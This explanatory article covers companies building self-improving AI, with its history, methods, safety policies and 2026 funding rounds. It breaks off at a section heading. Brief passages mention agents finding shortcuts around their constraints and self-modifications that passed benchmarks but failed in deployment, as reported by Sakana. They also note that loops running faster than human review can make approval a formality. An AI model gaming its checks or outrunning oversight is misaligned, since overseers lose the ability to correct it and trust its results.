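# Companies building self-improving AI: how they are funded and what safety would require

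## What self-improving AI means

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to make better AI, with each improved system helping to produce the next. In its full form, no human does the research. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and for decades it stayed mostly in theory papers and science fiction. By 2026 it was a goal of the largest AI companies and the entire business of several new ones.

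According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use "self-improving AI" for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI that does this work with full autonomy. Self-improving AI in the broader sense is years old, since programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, but no company has announced a fully autonomous version.

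*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines self-improving AI as a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modification, and uses the revised system in the next round of improvement. The last condition matters most. An AI that finds one good change is useful, but the process is recursive only if that change goes into whatever looks for the next one. The definition doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together.

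### How companies make a model

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the weights after every error to make the right answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, an automatic scorer grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers evaluate a new version by running it on safety tests and on fixed sets of problems, called benchmarks, to find out whether it beats the old one. Once training ends, they normally freeze the weights, so customers' conversations do not alter the model, and a better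 model usually requires another training run.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system that observes the current state, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, looks at the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. The software that turns a model into an agent is called the harness, and it consists of the standing instructions (prompts), the tool definitions, the memory, and the code that connects them.

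All of this depends on compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and experiment on them. Researchers need the experiments because they can seldom tell whether a new training method works without trying it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that each year better chips give about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times more on hardware, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplied together, these give a little over elevenfold growth a year in "effective" compute, which the report rounds down to ten. Better algorithms come from research, and they let a company do more with its existing chips, as though it had bought more of them. AI that does research could therefore speed up the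 algorithmic gains without waiting for a new chip factory.

Few companies have the compute to train models at or near the highest current level of ability. Those that do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

### Four things sold as self-improvement

The easiest version to build is an agent that rewrites its own harness, the code and prompts around the model, while the model's weights stay frozen. Since a harness is ordinary text, an agent that can edit software can edit it too, and Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. An automatic test that people chose beforehand usually determines whether a change is approved. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), for example, each agent altered its own code and a coding benchmark scored the result. The altered agent could then make further changes,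 but the underlying model never improved, and the agents could not edit the procedure for choosing which agents to build on.

Frontier labs mostly use the term differently, to mean AI that automates the experiments behind a better model. Agents write training code, run trials and analyse the results, and successful changes go into the next model's training. Software that runs this cycle of proposing, testing and keeping or rejecting changes by itself is called an automated research loop. The changes apply to the successor, not to the model doing the work. People still control approvals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that humans at OpenAI set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Faster training code can help with the next experiment the same day, but the company gets a more able AI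 researcher only after it has trained the new model and put it to work.

A model can also change its own weights during use, through a small amount of training prompted by the current question or session. Researchers call this test-time training. No person could plausibly review an update for every query, so an automatic signal has to replace human approval. The gains are mostly short-lived. Chen and colleagues describe test-time updates as lasting for one session, after which the next user starts from the old weights. By the test given earlier, this is self-modification without recursion. If a company instead let the updates accumulate, the model in use would drift away from the one its developers had evaluated. Genewein and colleagues list this lasting form of continual learning among the large open problems.

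Another form of self-improvement is AI that designs the chips it runs on. AI-assisted hardware design already exists, and Genewein and colleagues count it among the weak, non-autonomous improvement loops that are arguably running now. They also mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, has improved production chip circuits. This loop changes the hardware, not the model's weights or harness. Engineers have to check each design before a factory makes the chip. The finished chip feeds the next round by adding compute for training and experiments, but this is the slowest of these loops because better designs don't let a company speed up manufacturing at will.

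Each of these methods depends on what Chen and colleagues call an evaluator, which decides what counts as "better". It may be a proof checker, software tests, another model or a human judge. They find that self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most rigorous, as with formal proofs, and weakest where a model assesses itself with no outside check. This is one reason code and training speed came first. A computer can time a program much more easily than it can judge whether a research question was worth asking.

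### Partial loops and the full loop

In a partial loop, people still do some of the research or approve its results, while a full loop involves no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines the full form as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with complete autonomy, and describes the stages leading to it. Until 2023, the company's staff wrote their own code. Then they copied snippets from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. By 2026, agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The essay dates the last stage, "closing the loop", to "20XX?" and states that Anthropic has not reached it.

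Chen and colleagues distinguish two arrangements between these extremes. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal judges each change, and a person only audits outcomes and controls deployment. Nearly all the work in their survey uses the second. But they could only count published research, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that publish selectively.

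Humans still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and they check the results because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own work, according to Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI. Yang, quoted in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026), an article for Der Spiegel, considered checking the real gap. OpenAI distinguishes between its current and planned systems by who chooses the research questions. In September 2026 it said it had an "automated research intern", which, as Fortune (2026) explained, carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The "automated AI researcher" that it plans for March 2028 would set its own research questions and need less supervision. Also in September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, which ABC News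 explained as Claude being able to complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising.

Whether the loop is partial or full affects how fast AI improves and how much control people have over it. In a partial loop, the human share of the work limits the pace. Anthropic had already reached that limit by the middle of 2026, when agents were producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck. In a full loop, according to the essay, the pace would depend on available compute and how quickly AI finds more efficient algorithms. A person who must approve each round can refuse, but if the rounds come faster than that person can read them, the approval is a formality and the loop is closer to full than it appears on an organisation chart.

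### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage in *The Singularity* (2010) but stops just before this condition.

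Chalmers spelled out the step that Good left compressed. Suppose that people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it builds. The chain continues only if each machine does what it is able to do, so Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems.

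Good's argument does not establish how fast an intelligence explosion would happen, and his own forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was wrong. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which Ray Solomonoff argued for in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the process well short of infinite speed. Either explosion could happen without the other, and Good's argument supports only the intelligence explosion.

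The best-known exact design for a self-improving program is in *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved, from axioms describing its hardware, its software and its goal, that the rewrite will serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. Developers have dropped the proof requirement because nobody can supply such a proof for a realistic system. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) observed that the proof would have to cover all later rewrites too, and Zhang and colleagues note that even a new tool may help one agent and confuse another. Developers instead run tests, which take far less work than a proof but guarantee far less, since a change that raises a benchmark score may do nothing, or do harm, elsewhere.

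### Why the idea became a business plan in 2026

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. The companies of 2026 start with much less capable systems, which carry out research well but are worse at choosing research problems, and they expect this partial automation to help build the rest. This route became believable once AI systems could do parts of the work. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. AI research also suits automation. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in the field comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A computer can often score the results of that kind of work.

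A partial loop is worth paying for even if the full one is never achieved, because an engineer who can direct a team of agents gets more done now. This removes some of the risk for investors, who are otherwise counting on a very large return from the full loop. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, told Der Spiegel that he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Schlak remarks that such odds can look worthwhile to investors when the possible return has no obvious limit. Clune's company raised more than $650 million within a few months.

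*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase spread widely after Anthropic's essay. It quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest very large seed rounds (a start-up's earliest funding) had gone to companies working on self-improving AI. The article also stresses that agents that take requests from engineers are far from running the whole endeavour. It quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

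Good also considered how an ultraintelligent machine would be funded. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, in the prices of the time, and suspected that even this would be hard to raise "without first building the machine". But he expected people and computers working closely together to do impressive things well before such a machine existed, and he thought these would attract large grants for the rest of the work. He guessed that this would happen by about 1980.

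## The companies and what they plan to automate

Most of the start-ups that raised money for self-improving AI in 2026 have similar plans. They want to automate AI research first, because their own staff can use the result immediately, and then apply the same system to medicine, materials or energy. They differ more in who would get to use the system and how much they have shown anyone so far.

### Recursive

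Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, announced itself on 13 May 2026, when it was about four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no product. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, was previously chief scientist at Salesforce and founded the search engine You.com. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) lists seven co-founders, including Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta; Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London and former principal scientist at Google DeepMind; and Alexey Dosovitskiy, who co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on computer vision. Another co-founder, Jeff Clune, worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that rewrote its own code, and four of his co-authors have joined him at Recursive.

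GV, the Alphabet venture fund that co-led Recursive's funding, summarizes the idea in its article *Recursive Superintelligence*: "AI is code, and now AI can code." Recursive's initial goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that works on AI itself. GV gives no test for reaching that number, so it is better read as a statement of scale than as a milestone. Later targets include new drugs, battery chemistry and fusion. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that Rocktäschel's motivation comes from the novelist Stanisław Lem, who imagined an "information barrier" where knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. Rocktäschel hopes to get past it by automating the scientific method.

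Recursive's preferred method is open-ended search, which it models on evolution. An ordinary optimiser keeps only the best-scoring version of a program, while an open-ended one also archives what the company calls "interestingly different discoveries", including some that score worse, because a later advance may build on one of them. This helps the search escape dead ends but makes the results harder to predict, as Clune has acknowledged in several papers on the safety of such algorithms.

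GV, which backs Recursive, writes that the company's system learns to find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own codebase. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, told a Fortune conference in December 2026 that people set the terms, saying "we define the rewards, we define the environments" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). Both accounts could be right if the AI writes practice tests for a goal that people have set. But if its tests determine which changes are kept, the AI is partly choosing what "better" means, and people have less control than Socher's account suggests.

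As of May, Recursive planned to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system by the middle of the year. On 11 June it published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), with results on three benchmarks for training models and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. Later in the year it released its first model, a small coding model called Flint that anyone can download for free. *Introducing Flint* calls the model a practical test of the "Eureka Machine", the company's automated research system, which helped with nearly every part of building it. Recursive is the machine's main user so far, but in a July 2026 talk transcribed by Conffab, Socher said it would eventually invent "pretty much all future inventions for humanity".

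In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune makes the fullest case of any of the founders for building self-improving AI. Clune writes of losing sleep over the dangers, but expects superintelligence to cure diseases, create abundance and relieve pressure on ecosystems, and thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. Clune also considers self-improving AI inevitable, and concludes that people who care about safety should be among those building it. Finally, Clune argues that the same algorithms can make AI safer, and cites Rainbow Teaming, which was developed by people now at Recursive. In Rainbow Teaming, a program generates a wide variety of hostile prompts to find the ones that make a model misbehave, and developers can then fix those weaknesses.

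Clune's argument relies heavily on the assumption that somebody will build the technology anyway. If so, a careful team improves the odds of a good outcome. But a well-funded new company may also speed up the technology's arrival, leaving everyone less time to prepare, and Clune doesn't consider that risk. In the essay, Clune promises that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment" and scale up those efforts "as needed", but doesn't specify what would show that more is needed.

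### Mirendil

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025 to start Mirendil. Neyshabur, the chief executive, had spent more than five years at Alphabet and co-led research on reasoning for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Mehta, the chief technology officer, helped launch Anthropic's efforts to automate parts of its research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). Mirendil intends to sell something similar.

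Mirendil's customers would be organizations outside the big AI labs. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) explains that the big labs use AI to build AI in-house, but their terms of service forbid others from using the labs' models to do the same. Mirendil wants to offer a platform whose AI designs experiments, searches for good settings, evaluates the resulting models and runs the next round of training. Neyshabur calls this "AI for AI for science". A university biology lab, for example, could use the platform to build a model of drug targets without employing a machine-learning team. *Mirendil*, by Kleiner Perkins, one of the company's investors, argues that a lab using AI for chemistry or robotics today "has to become a frontier AI lab first", which few can afford.

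When news of Mirendil first came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* described it as a venture that would use AI to advance fields like biology and materials science. By June the emphasis had changed, and Kleiner Perkins was writing that "the loop is the product".

Selling the loop to customers creates a problem that AI labs do not have when they use it themselves. A lab knows what it wants from a training run and has specialists who notice when a score looks too good. A biologist using Mirendil's platform would need a scoring test that stays reliable while agents try thousands of ways to raise the score, and may lack the expertise to spot a model that passes for the wrong reasons. How well the platform handles this probably matters as much as how capable its agents are.

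Nobody outside Mirendil can judge that yet, because the company had no product when it announced its funding in June. A Mirendil job advertisement describes a company that trains its own models "end-to-end" and has staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and elsewhere. Training its own models would make Mirendil less dependent on the labs its staff left, but would take much more compute than building a harness around another company's model.

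### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. Between them, they had worked on Google's search engine, its TensorFlow machine-learning software, Gemini and much of the underlying infrastructure. The company wants to automate what it calls the experimental loop, the cycle of running an experiment and refining the approach. People mostly do this one step at a time, while software can run thousands of experiments in parallel.

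Discovery Loop plans to automate machine learning first, acting as its "own first customer" by using the system to improve its own technology. It then hopes to take on the Grand Challenges, a list of engineering problems from the US National Academy of Engineering that includes better medicines, clean water and affordable solar power. The founders believe their approach can solve any learning loop "with measurable outcomes". That condition suits machine learning much better than medicine, because a small training run can return a score in hours, while a drug trial needs patients and may take years, however quickly an AI proposes drugs.

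*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reported in December that the company had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. It had written its own version control, file storage, scheduling software and coding harness to control where each experiment ran and use the results to improve the system automatically. It had also begun sharing early results with a few companies. Dean says the team's productivity per person is "at least 10x" what its members have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics", but the post doesn't name the metrics, give any benchmark results or define a loop. Most machine learning experiments fail, so 5,000 loops might have produced many improvements or a handful, and the count is evidence only of the system's scale, not of the quality of its discoveries.

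Discovery Loop, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Dean says Discovery Loop aims to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". The legal form gives directors some legal protection if they put a public purpose ahead of profit, but it doesn't by itself require any particular test, safeguard or limit on what the loop may change.

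### Sakana AI's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, has a longer published record on self-improvement than the three start-ups above. In 2026 it set up the RSI Lab to redesign AI development "with AI". The lab works directly with David Ha, the company's co-founder and chief executive, according to Sakana AI's *Member of Technical Staff, RSI Lab*. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, is the company's chief scientific adviser and helps direct the lab's research.

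Sakana AI's founding announcement, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the lab's earlier systems. In 2024 a language model invented DiscoPOP, a new method for training language models to produce preferred answers. Sakana built the Darwin Gödel Machine with the University of British Columbia in 2025, so Sakana and Recursive both trace their ideas to the same project. The system raised its own score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. Another agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. The AI Scientist, probably Sakana's best-known system, generates research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

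Unlike its American rivals, Sakana relies on modest compute. Japan has plenty of computing power by global standards but little compared with the largest American companies, and Sakana treats this as a useful constraint. Its ShinkaEvolve system solved optimisation problems after trying only 150 candidate programs, where a cruder search would need far more. The plan has four stages: models designed from the start to act as agents, an AI Scientist that uses them, agents that write and verify the code of their own underlying models, and finally self-improvement cheap enough for the intended users, countries and institutions that could never afford a giant cluster.

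The results so far support only part of this. ShinkaEvolve used existing language models to search for programs, and its count of 150 attempts doesn't include the compute used to train those models. Training each new generation of a large model may still take a lot of compute, however efficient the search for ideas becomes.

Sakana is unusually frank about failures in its own work. It reports self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, evolutionary loops that drifted from the conditions they were meant for, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these failures "the central engineering problem" of recursive self-improvement. In response, it promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build "verifiable safeguards" into its loops from the start. Outsiders can check the promise about negative results more easily than the one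 about safeguards, because they can see whether Sakana publishes any.

### Ricursive Intelligence, Deep Cogito and Weco

Several other start-ups work on narrower parts of the problem. Ricursive Intelligence, a different company from Recursive, works on the hardware loop, in which AI designs the chips that AI runs on. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led AlphaChip, a Google project that used reinforcement learning to arrange the components of a chip. Its likely customers are companies that want a custom chip but lack the large engineering team normally needed to design one.

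Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company that Drishan Arora co-founded, publishes the trained weights of its models for anyone to use. It gives a model extra computing time to reason toward better answers, trains the model to reach those answers with less reasoning, then repeats the process with the improved model. Weco, based in London, offers engineers an agent called AIDE. A user supplies code and a way to score it, and the agent writes many versions, tests each and builds on the most promising. Weco's version of self-improvement is much more modest than Recursive's, but engineers can already use it on their own problems.

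### The frontier labs' goals

The largest labs share the start-ups' aim, but their businesses don't depend entirely on it. OpenAI has been the most specific about its plans. In September 2026 it said it had met its research-intern goal, and its target date for the automated researcher is March 2028. Earlier in 2026 it reported that its GPT-5.5 model had developed a method that made text generation more than 20% faster, a small example of a model improving the system it runs on.

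Anthropic has published stages rather than a deadline. The Next Web reported that Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, sees about a 60% chance that an AI system able to train a more powerful successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is for the whole field and is not a company target, though Anthropic is among the companies best placed to build such a system. Clune gives more cautious odds of 50% within five years, despite running a start-up that depends on the idea.

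Anthropic also wants to automate safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for the problem people may later face of supervising AI more capable than they are. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and learned from the results, and they outperformed human researchers. The team wanted to automate this work because it had more promising directions than people to pursue them. The result supports Clune's hope that self-improvement can serve safety, but the problem was well specified, and much of safety research consists of working out what the problem is.

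In a November 2026 statement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for some of its recent progress. Its best-known self-improvement tool is AlphaEvolve, a program-search system that has improved chip circuits. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has reportedly told staff that better AI coding is a path to "AI takeoff", meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress.

### Staff, compute and access to strong models

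The start-ups are much smaller than these labs. Discovery Loop had 43 people in December 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. The start-ups are in effect betting that agents will do most of the research, which should make headcount matter less. Flint is some evidence for this, since Recursive's small team and its agents built it from scratch in under four months. But Flint is a model for laptops, and Recursive warns that it may need more guidance than larger commercial models.

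Compute is harder to do without, because every automated experiment uses some and more agents run more experiments. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* quotes an Amazon executive saying that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". Amazon rents out compute, so it would benefit from that demand. Dean maintains that Discovery Loop already runs experiments on the scale of much larger organisations. That may be true of small experiments, which are most of what a young research loop needs. But results from small models do not always carry over to large ones, and checking whether they do eventually requires paying for a large training run.

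The labs also have the advantage of internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that built it. They can use their strongest model for research months before customers see it, or without ever releasing it. A start-up has to train its own model or rent a public one from a competitor that sets the price and terms. Discovery Loop plans to use "frontier AI models", while Mirendil is training its own.

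The start-ups do have fewer distractions than the labs, which earn their money by selling access to models and have to divide chips and engineers between customers and research. A company with no customers can design everything around the loop, as Discovery Loop did with its software.

### Published evidence and safety policies

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Such policies usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Nvidia. None of the start-ups in this section was on the list. Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop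 were too new for their absence to mean much, but Sakana had existed for two years.

In December 2026, the website menus of the start-ups Recursive and Discovery Loop did not link to a safety policy, and neither did Discovery Loop's footer. Recursive's menu linked to its updates, home page and job openings. Discovery Loop's menu and footer linked to its approach, mission, team, blog, careers, privacy policy and terms of use.

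| Company | What it plans to automate | Intended users | Published evidence | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | AI research, then other sciences | Itself first | Results on three benchmarks; Flint's weights | General commitments; no policy linked from its site |
| Mirendil | Building and training specialised AI models | Outside scientists and organisations | No product as of June 2026 | Unknown |
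| Discovery Loop | Experiments in machine learning, then science and engineering | Itself first; a few companies have early results | A count of improvement loops | None linked from its site |
| Sakana AI's RSI Lab | AI development on modest compute | Countries and institutions without giant clusters | Research papers and open-source code | Pledges of openness and "verifiable safeguards"; not on METR's 2025 list |
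| OpenAI | AI research, with an automated researcher by March 2028 | Itself | Its own reports on internal use | Published |
| Anthropic | AI research, including safety research | Itself | Essay on its progress; weak-to-strong study with code | Published |
| Google DeepMind | Algorithm discovery and AI research | Itself and other parts of Google | AlphaEvolve results | Published |

Small companies can write such policies too. METR's list includes Magic, a coding start-up far smaller than the labs. A published threshold commits a company before it has a valuable model, and employees, customers and regulators can hold the company to it. Recursive has instead promised to increase its safety work "as needed", which lets the company decide when more is needed. That promise could still turn out to be stricter in practice than another company's thresholds.

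## Where the money comes from and what it buys

Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop raised $2.05 billion between May and December 2026, and none had a product on sale when it announced its funding. Much of the money will go on computing power rented from cloud companies. Part of it will then reach chip makers, some of which are also investors in the start-ups.

### From investor to chip maker

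Most venture capital comes from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, which commit money to a venture firm for about ten years. The firm uses the money to buy newly issued shares in young companies. A start-up pays no interest on this money and normally owes nothing if the business fails. The investors profit only if somebody later buys their shares for more than they paid, usually when a larger company takes over the start-up or when the start-up sells shares to the public. A company such as Nvidia can instead invest its own profits directly.

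The start-up spends the money mainly on staff and compute. Most young companies rent compute from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rather than build data centres, which take years and cost billions. The provider pays for the buildings, electricity and chips, often with borrowed money, and recovers the cost from rent.

The money reaches chip makers last. A cloud provider buys most of its chips before it knows who will rent them, so a new rental contract leads to a chip sale only if the provider runs short. Amazon and Google also design their own chips, and rent for those does not reach Nvidia or AMD.

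### The 2026 rounds

The figures below come from SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) and from Dina and Dean's accounts of the other two rounds.

| Company | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 13 May | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV, Greycroft | Nvidia, AMD Ventures |
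| Mirendil | 24 June | $200 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins | Nvidia |
| Discovery Loop | 2 December | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Alphabet, more than 200 individuals |

Recursive's pre-money valuation, the value the company and its investors agreed on before the new investment, was $4 billion, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, which cites the Financial Times. Adding the $650 million investment gives a post-money valuation of $4.65 billion. The new investors' share of the company is $650 million divided by that total, or about 14%.

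The same early report put the round at $500 million or more, with enough interest to reach $1 billion. If Recursive was valued at $4 billion before the investment, $500 million would have bought 11% of the company and $1 billion 20%. Start-ups that can raise more than they need often stop early because each extra dollar leaves the founders and staff with a smaller share.

Mirendil's investors hold 20% of the company if its $1 billion valuation includes their money and about 17% if it doesn't. There is no way to tell what share Discovery Loop's investors hold. The company would be worth $6 billion if it sold them a fifth of itself and $12 billion if it sold them a tenth.

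Recursive received $650 million in cash. The other $4 billion of its valuation is the value this sale implies for the shares that were not sold, and it is based almost entirely on expectations. According to SiliconANGLE, You.com, Socher's previous company, was worth $1.5 billion in 2025. Investors valued Recursive at three times as much before it had anything to sell.

### Why investors pay before there is a product

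GV gives two main reasons for backing Recursive. One is that training ever larger models will not be enough for "true reasoning and scientific discovery", so the industry needs a second, independent source of progress. As evidence that such a source exists, GV points to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a light bulb, while AI needs whole data centres. The comparison suggests that far more efficient designs are possible, but not that Recursive's method will find them.

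GV's other reason is the team. It regards companies that define a new industry as "human capital companies at their core", so it is willing to judge the founders when there is no product. Dean makes a similar case for Discovery Loop, whose 43 staff include three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for researchers early or midway in their careers. The round comes to about $28 million per employee. A strong team also gives investors some protection, because a larger company may buy a failing AI start-up just to hire its researchers.

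The size of the possible return matters at least as much. Suppose, for illustration, that Recursive will be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor who buys at a $4.65 billion valuation breaks even on average if the chance of success is 0.465%, or about 1 in 215. In practice, the chance has to be higher. Later funding rounds might halve the investor's share, which would double the required chance to 0.93%. If success also takes five years and the investor wants a 30% annual return for the risk and the wait, the required chance rises to about 3.5%.

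Clune's estimate of a 50% chance of self-improving AI within five years is far higher, but it covers the whole field, and Recursive's investors need Recursive to be among the companies that profit. If they accept Clune's odds, they must also believe that Recursive has about a 7% chance of being the winner once the technology arrives. That is a demanding but not absurd bet on a company with a few dozen employees, competing with labs that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

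The weak point in this reasoning is the trillion-dollar figure. If success would make Recursive worth $100 billion, still an extraordinary result, the required chance of success rises from 3.5% to about 35%. Almost any price looks reasonable if the assumed payoff is large enough, and nobody has data on what a self-improving AI company would be worth. It might be worth less than expected because competitors copy its methods, or because customers pay no more for its discoveries than for a rival's.

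*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, treats the deal as a sign of how much the meaning of "seed" has stretched. The company was about three months old and had said little about what it intended to sell. Seed rounds used to be small so that investors could fund a prototype and see the results before deciding whether to put in more. Investors give up much of that control when the first round is $1.2 billion. Founders can fairly answer that a small round would not test the idea, since an automated research system needs a lot of compute before anyone can tell whether it works.

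Investors offered both Discovery Loop and Recursive more money than the companies accepted, which is evidence of what investors believe but not of how well the technology works. Recursive announced its funding four weeks before it published any results, so outsiders had no results to check the price against. The individuals who backed Discovery Loop are better placed than most to judge it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI who disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is. But Dean does not say how much each of them invested, and the amounts could have been very small.

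### What Recursive's money buys

On 28 July 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would spend $410 million with AWS over several years. That is about 63% of the cash Recursive raised in May. If Recursive paid all of it from that cash, $240 million would be left for salaries, data, offices and everything else. But cloud customers normally pay over the course of the contract, so Recursive could cover some of the later bills with new investment or sales.

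At an illustrative price of $3 an hour to rent one AI chip, $410 million pays for about 137 million chip-hours, or about 5,200 chips running continuously for three years. That is enough for a very large number of small experiments, but not for a single training run as large as those at the frontier labs.

Cloud rental suits this kind of research because the price depends on chip-hours. A hundred chips for one day cost about the same as one chip for a hundred days, so a start-up can get its answers much sooner. Jason Bennett, the AWS executive responsible for start-ups, says the contract will let Recursive turn "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery". But extra chips save much less time when each experiment builds on the result of the last.

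Recursive and AWS also plan to develop infrastructure together for automated AI research. AWS could rent that infrastructure to Recursive's competitors, so the deal may be worth more to Amazon than the $410 million.

### Why chip makers invest

Nvidia invested in both Recursive and Mirendil, and AMD, its main rival in AI chips, joined the Recursive round through its venture arm. The announcements don't show how much either chip maker invested. Chip makers can hope to profit from their shares like any other investor, but they also have their own reasons to invest.

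Nvidia gains if the start-up's whole field grows. A research system that runs experiments around the clock uses chips constantly, and if such systems work, many other companies will want one. Nvidia also has an interest in keeping independent AI companies in business. Its largest customers include Amazon and Google, which are designing chips to replace some of those they buy from Nvidia. Having many smaller buyers would make Nvidia less dependent on them.

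The investment may also give a chip maker an early view of what its future customers will need. Engineers settle a chip's design years before it goes on sale, and automated research could require a different balance of memory, speed and networking from today's large training runs. Talking to Recursive's engineers may help a chip maker predict that balance. But Nvidia and AMD are both Recursive shareholders, so neither is likely to get this information exclusively.

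Chip makers invest in companies that are trying to get the same results from fewer chips. They are betting that lower costs will lead people to use so much more AI that total demand for chips still rises. So far it has risen, even as algorithms have improved quickly. If it stopped rising, their shares in these companies would make up for a little of the lost business.

### Why critics call the financing circular

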